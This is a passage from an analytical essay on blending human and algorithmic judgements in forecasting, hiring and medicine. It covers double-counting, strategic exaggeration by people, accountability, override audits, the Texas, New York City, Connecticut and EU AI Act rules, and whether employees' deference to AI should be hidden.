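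The advisers' written notes are more convincing. One adviser chose classes close together for a student whose health condition made walking difficult. Another looked for courses that might inspire a student who was at college only because of pressure from their father. Other reasons were more routine. Of the 166 reasons advisers gave for telling a student to book an appointment, 109 were low engagement, such as missed meetings, which software could count.

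The researchers had no record of what the software predicted for each student, so they couldn't tell when an adviser departed from its prediction. It is also unclear how anyone would blend this kind of knowledge into a risk score. The adviser's information about the student who couldn't walk far was more useful for finding a workable timetable than for changing a forecast.

### Counting the same forecast twice

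Even a blend with the right weight can go wrong if the person adjusts it afterwards. As an illustration, suppose the forecaster says 100, the algorithm says 140, and the software gives her forecast 30 per cent of the weight. It recommends:

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 140 = 128

She thinks 128 is too high, so she averages it with her own 100 and orders 114. But the 128 already included her forecast. In terms of the two original numbers, her order is:

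0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 140 = 114

Her real weight is 65 per cent, more than twice the 30 per cent the company intended. If her errors are unrelated to the algorithm's, the intended weight was almost ideal, with a typical error of 16.6, compared with 20.7 at 65 per cent. The company would then have done better to use the algorithm alone. She could easily believe she had been open-minded, since she moved halfway toward the advice. Someone who moved only a third of the way, as people typically do, would order about 109 and have a real weight of 77 per cent.

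The software could compensate, but to get an order of 128 from someone who averages its recommendation with her own, it would have to recommend 156. That is higher than either forecast, so she would probably stop trusting it.

No experiment appears to have tested whether people double-count their own forecasts in this way. The nearest evidence concerns people who forget that an AI has used the same facts as they have, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls correlation neglect. Radiologists seem to do this, according to a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). They gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and didn't allow for the overlap between the two. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists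 can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar conclusion about fact-checking. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and left the uncertain ones to people, who could see its prediction. Showing people the prediction added negligible benefit over just dividing up the cases. People underused the AI, and overconfidence in their own information explained this more than a lack of confidence in the AI did. Blending wouldn't fix that, because a forecaster who overrates her own forecast of 100 has the same reason to pull a blended 128 back toward it as she had with the algorithm's 140.

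### Exaggerating to get the result you want

The forecaster can double-count only if she makes the final decision. If the company orders whatever the software recommends, she can still get the order she wants by reporting a forecast she doesn't believe.

As a second illustration, suppose she wants the blend to equal 100. The algorithm still says 140 and her weight is still 30 per cent, so she has to report:

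(100 − 0.7 × 140) / 0.3 = 6.7

She must claim to expect about 7 sales to get an order of 100. If she is right about the roadworks, this helps the company, which would otherwise have ordered 128. But to pick that number, she needs to know both her weight and the algorithm's prediction. If she reports 7 and the algorithm predicts 110, the company orders only 79. If the algorithm predicts 150, even a report of zero leaves the order at 105.

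Exaggeration would also make the records of her accuracy misleading. A company that set her weight from her past accuracy would see forecasts of 7 for a product that sells 100, and would reasonably reduce her weight. She would then have to exaggerate more to have the same effect, and would soon reach zero, the lowest forecast she could give.

In laboratory experiments where groups set a number, such as a budget, by averaging votes, participants push their votes toward the extremes, even when the rule discards some of the most extreme votes. But those voters want different outcomes, whereas a forecaster paid for accuracy has less to gain from exaggerating. A salesperson whose bonus depends on beating the forecast has a stronger reason to report a low number. Whether employees skew their input to forecasting software in this way seems to be untested.

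Groups can reduce the temptation to exaggerate by using the median, the middle number, because someone who is already below it can't move it by going lower. This doesn't help with one person and one algorithm, since the median of two numbers is their average. If a colleague's forecast of 120 were added to forecasts of 100 and 140, the median would be 120, and it would stay there even if the forecaster reported 7 instead of 100.

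Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model a similar incentive for advisers. A financial adviser, for example, may expect a client to ask a chatbot for a second opinion, and can often predict what it will say. If the client will certainly consult it and has no opinion of her own, the adviser's best recommendation is:

target + (AI's weight / adviser's weight) × (target − AI's answer)

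If the target is 100, the AI's recommendation is 140, and the client puts 70 per cent of the weight on the AI and 30 per cent on the adviser, the adviser's best recommendation is again 6.7. The adviser should exaggerate much less if the client might not consult the AI, because she would then follow the adviser's recommendation as given. With a 50 per cent chance that she consults it, the best recommendation in the model is about 92. A forecaster might exaggerate less for the same reason if her company blended only some of her forecasts and used the rest unchanged.

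The comparison with blending is imperfect. The adviser is trying to influence a person, who might notice that 7 is absurd and stop listening, while a fixed formula would still include it. The adviser in the basic model also knows the AI's answer in advance, but a forecaster usually has to report before seeing the algorithm's answer.

Liu and Sinchaisri also tested exaggerated advice in a forecasting game played by 69 people in a university course. In some rounds, the advice from a city's own AI was exactly as far from the right answer as a personal AI's advice, but on the opposite side, so averaging the two would have given a perfect forecast. Participants were off by 24.9 on average in these rounds, compared with 30.3 when the city's AI gave ordinary advice. The difference could be chance, since the 95 per cent interval runs from an improvement of 15.4 to a worsening of 4.5.

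The exaggeration probably didn't work better partly because participants also used their own first forecasts. In their final answers in earlier rounds with both AIs, they gave about 37 per cent of the weight to the city's AI, 28 per cent to the personal AI and 35 per cent to their own first forecast. The researchers wrote the exaggerated advice and already knew the right answers, so the game tested how people respond to such advice, not whether they would exaggerate too.

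## What is lost when no one can say whose judgement was followed?

Blending human and algorithmic judgement can produce fewer mistakes than using either alone, but the mistakes are harder to trace. Suppose a recruiter and a program each score job applicants out of 100, and the company interviews anyone whose average is at least 65. The recruiter gives one applicant 80 and the program gives her 40, so her average is 60 and she doesn't get an interview. If the company stores only the average, she can't find out that the recruiter wanted to meet her, and the recruiter may not remember.

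### Tracing mistakes

If the 60 later turns out to be unfair, the company needs to know which score was at fault, because that determines who else it has wronged. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, distinguish "retail bias", which comes from individual people's decisions and has limited reach, from "wholesale bias", which an automated system applies to everyone it processes. The company should recheck the applicants the recruiter scored if she was at fault, or everyone if the program was. A company that kept only the averages wouldn't know whom to recheck, or whether to retrain the recruiter or replace the program.

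Mistakes can also cancel out for years without anyone noticing. If the sales forecaster tends to predict 20 too few sales and the algorithm 20 too many, an equal blend is right on average, as it would be if neither were biased. When the forecaster retires and the company relies on the algorithm alone, it starts ordering 20 too many. The company could have found both errors much earlier by recording the two forecasts separately.

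Disagreement is useful information too, and a blend removes it. A blended 50 per cent chance of cancer could mean that the radiologist and the AI both put it at 50, or that one put it at 10 and the other at 90, in which case somebody should look at the scan again.

Employers also learn less about which of their staff are skilled, as they do in Weitzner's model when managers can't see the algorithm's answer.

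### Who answers for a blended decision?

Adensamer and colleagues borrow a distinction between responsibility, which is an obligation to do a task properly, and accountability, which is liability for making sure that someone does. Managers can delegate responsibility, but usually not accountability that comes from the law or the organisation's rules. A person can be held responsible for a decision made with an algorithm only if they also have the skills and knowledge to question it.

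The recruiter can answer for her own score of 80, but perhaps not for the program's 40. She also couldn't easily have changed the result, because to get this applicant an interview she would have had to give a score of 90, ten points more than she thought the applicant deserved. Adensamer and colleagues point out that staff often have no say in whether or how their employer uses such software. But blending gives them some influence over its output, which is a reason to hold them more responsible than people who only receive its advice.

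Whoever set the weights made a decision too. If the recruiter's score had counted for 62.5 per cent instead of 50, the applicant would have reached 65. The choice of weights affected her as much as either score did, but it is easy to overlook because it was probably made months earlier, in a meeting about software.

When a group is responsible for something but nobody can divide the responsibility among its members, philosophers call it the problem of many hands. Adensamer and colleagues call the equivalent problem inside an organisation a "responsibility vacuum". They worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour on guidelines and a digital tool, Vera, to help employers and works councils map who is responsible for what before they introduce an algorithmic system. If the system blends human input with an algorithm's output, the map should name someone responsible for each input and someone responsible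 for the weights. Their article is mainly a review with practical advice and doesn't test how people assign blame for blended decisions, so it is uncertain how often a vacuum would arise in practice.

### Counting overrides

Counting overrides is a weak way for a manager to check that staff review an algorithm's advice, even when the advice has no human input mixed in. Staff may override the advice just to look skilled, as Weitzner's low-skill analysts do.

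Blending weakens the test. Suppose the recruiter objects whenever a recommendation is more than 25 points from her own score. She would object to the program's 40 but accept the average of 60. She is reviewing as carefully as before, but the program's score now has to differ from hers by more than 50 points before she objects. A colleague who accepts every recommendation without reading it leaves the same record of no overrides. Some of the missing objections do no harm, since an equal blend halves the effect of the program's errors, but the override count can't show which ones.

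A better check would be for a company to plant a few absurd program scores, see whether recruiters notice, and correct the scores before they affect anyone. Adensamer and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in which people had to spot faulty recommendations from a diagnostic system that had worked well until then. Every participant was complacent to some extent, apparently because they didn't look at enough of the available information. Recruiters would need to see the program's score separately, because averaging makes an absurd score look less absurd.

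### What does the law require?

A doctor in Texas could use a blended recommendation and still easily comply with the state's law on AI in diagnosis. *S.B. No. 1188*, in effect since September 2025, allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence, break no other law, and review all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell their patients that they use it. Civil penalties go up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one, with a higher limit for misusing health information for financial gain.

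Providers have to tell patients that they use AI, but not whether they defer to it, so a radiologist who always follows the AI can give the same notice as one who never does. The Act's section on AI doesn't require either of them to record a separate opinion. A second Texas law, in effect since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI use clearly when they first provide care, with limited exceptions for emergencies, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*. That makes the notice harder to miss, but the law doesn't appear to require providers to say whose judgement was followed.

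**New York City.** Here a blend might escape the law altogether. Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York* limit that phrase to three uses of a program's score or other simplified output:

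- relying on it alone
- giving it more weight than any other single criterion
- using it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions

The recruiter's company gives half the weight to the program's score and half to hers. Read literally, the law doesn't cover the program, because its score doesn't have more weight than any other criterion. If the company instead gave the program 40 per cent and split the recruiter's share into three ratings worth 20 per cent each, the program would count for less but the law would cover it.

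The answer also depends on which number is the program's output. If it is the average of 60, and the company chooses whom to interview from that number alone, the first use applies. The rules define a simplified output partly by whether a computer helps to choose the inputs or their importance, so a system that learns how much weight to give the recruiter is more likely to count than one that always gives her half the weight. A lawyer could argue either side of whether the third use applies, because the program's 40 defeated the recruiter's view but no step in the process overruled her. This matters because, according to Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, uses outside the three categories appear to need no bias audit.

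The city's enforcement is unlikely to settle such questions soon. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit in which the state comptroller found that the responsible department received very few complaints. The department had found few problems in a sample of companies, but the comptroller reviewed the same sample and found many more potential violations. Rejected applicants have little chance of noticing that a blend of human input and an algorithm produced the decision, so complaints are a poor way to detect one.

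From October 2027, Connecticut's law will apply a broader test, covering tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. The program's score of 40 changed the result from an interview to a rejection, so the program would probably be covered whatever the score's exact weight.

The European Union's AI Act requires more, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet because lawmakers postponed them in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to National Law Review, the earlier date covers AI in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the later date covers medical devices.

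High-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three required purposes of these logs: identifying risks, monitoring the product after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation in use. They do not specify whether a log must separate the human's judgement from the machine's. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion about who delegated what and whether anyone exercised oversight.

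Blending makes it easier to record the recruiter's own opinion. When she only reads a program's score, she may never record what she thought. When the system uses her score as an input, an ordinary log would include it. The log can also include the program's score of 40 if the system calculates it before averaging the two. If her score goes straight into the model, there may be no separate program score to record.

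The oversight rules are harder to meet. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text with the 2026 amendments, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If the program malfunctions and gives a good applicant 10, the recruiter's 80 raises the average to 45, which looks like a weak applicant rather than a broken program. Showing only the average could therefore fall short of the rules, and the recruiter should see the program's score separately. But the rules concern what the overseer can see, so a company could show the 10 to the recruiter and not to her manager, who may not be an overseer.

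For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately verify each match, with possible exceptions for police and border control. If the match score already included the first person's opinion, the second person's check would not be fully independent.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight, and recommends documenting who the reviewer is, what they can decide and what triggers an intervention. Organisations must tell people about high-risk systems that make decisions about them or "assist in making decisions", in the wording quoted by activeMind.legal. A system that blends human and algorithmic input can satisfy all this if it logs both inputs and the overseer can see them, but the person being judged may still not learn which input decided the case.

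### Four ways to arrange it

A company can hide deference from managers without losing the evidence. The main options differ in who holds the records:

| Arrangement | What an evaluator sees | What an auditor can recover | Which incentive remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff consult the AI privately | Final decisions and results | Little about deference, unless the software keeps a history | To be right |
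| Blended advice with sealed logs of both inputs | The blend, the final decision and the result | Both inputs, the weights and the final decision | To be right, and to exaggerate one's input if one wants a different result |
| Reliance reported only for whole teams | Each person's results and the team's average reliance | The average, or individual cases if the company also keeps sealed records | To be right, with a small share of any penalty on the team |
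| Full disclosure | Both inputs and everyone's reliance | The same | To look independent, or to look keen on AI if the employer rewards that |

Sealed logs keep the most evidence for an investigation while hiding it from day-to-day management. But a firm that has promised not to look may later be tempted to, a weakness Weitzner also sees in private consultation. The temptation is probably strongest before promotions or redundancies, when staff have most to fear. A sealed log makes looking easier because the evidence is already in a file. European law will add to the problem by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

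Staff who doubt the promise that the log will stay sealed will behave partly as if their manager were watching. In the bear example from Almog's model, an unwatched worker switches whenever she is less than 85 per cent sure of her own answer, and being watched lowers that cutoff to 49 per cent. If she thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that her manager will open the log, the expected penalty falls from 0.36 to 0.09 and her cutoff is 76 per cent. So even an unreliable seal helps in this model, though one manager who looks could change what everyone expects.

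A company could make the promise more credible by giving the key to someone outside management, such as a works council or an external auditor, and by recording every time anyone opens the log. It would also have to keep the log for more than six months, because a missed tumour can take longer than that to cause symptoms.

Team-level reporting weakens the penalty, because in a team of ten one person's extra switch raises the average by only a tenth as much as it raises her own rate. The same calculation then gives a penalty of 0.036, and she switches whenever she is less than 81 per cent sure. But a manager can sometimes work out one person's rate from the team averages. If the team's reliance is 40 per cent one month and 37 per cent the next, when one member is on leave and nobody else has changed, the absent member's rate was 10 × 40 − 9 × 37, or 67 per cent. Members of small teams with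 frequent absences would have little protection.

Weitzner also mentions putting the people who use an algorithm in charge of developing it, so that following it would reflect less badly on them. He doubts this would work widely, because most corporate treasurers, for example, probably know little about deep learning.

### Is it right to hide deference?

One argument for concealment is that disclosure can make decisions worse. In Almog's study, workers made more mistakes when an evaluator could see their reliance on AI. Weitzner cites research by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients rated doctors lower for using computerised recommendations. If a doctor rejects good advice to avoid that reaction, her patient is worse off. It may also be unfair to demand more openness about advice just because it came from software, since a doctor who asks a colleague about a scan doesn't usually tell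 the patient whose view prevailed.

The people affected have practical reasons to want to know whose judgement was followed. A patient who seeks a second opinion may get the same AI's opinion twice if both doctors deferred to it. A client may be paying an expert's fee for the output of software she could have subscribed to for much less. A defendant is even worse off if a judge cites a risk score to support a decision and the score already contains the judge's own assessment, because the defence must then argue against what look like two independent opinions.

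People may also welcome concealment for bad reasons. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as lenders, with an AI predicting who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations, which is consistent with wilful ignorance. The effect faded when the explanations looked purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. Chan's experiment didn't involve blended advice, but a lender whose own rating is part of a score could tell herself the decision was hers and never ask what the program contributed.

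Hiding deference from an employer is easier to defend than hiding it from the person whose case it is. The stigma that distorts decisions at work comes largely from people who control pay and promotion, and a hospital can keep reliance records from them without keeping the records from patients. It could announce that its doctors consult AI, that managers can't see who followed it, and that patients can request both opinions in their own case. Some doctors would still have an incentive to look independent, because they would worry about their patients' reactions. But a patient deciding whether to have surgery has a strong claim to know that her doctor and the software disagreed, and protecting the doctor's image is a poor reason not to tell her.
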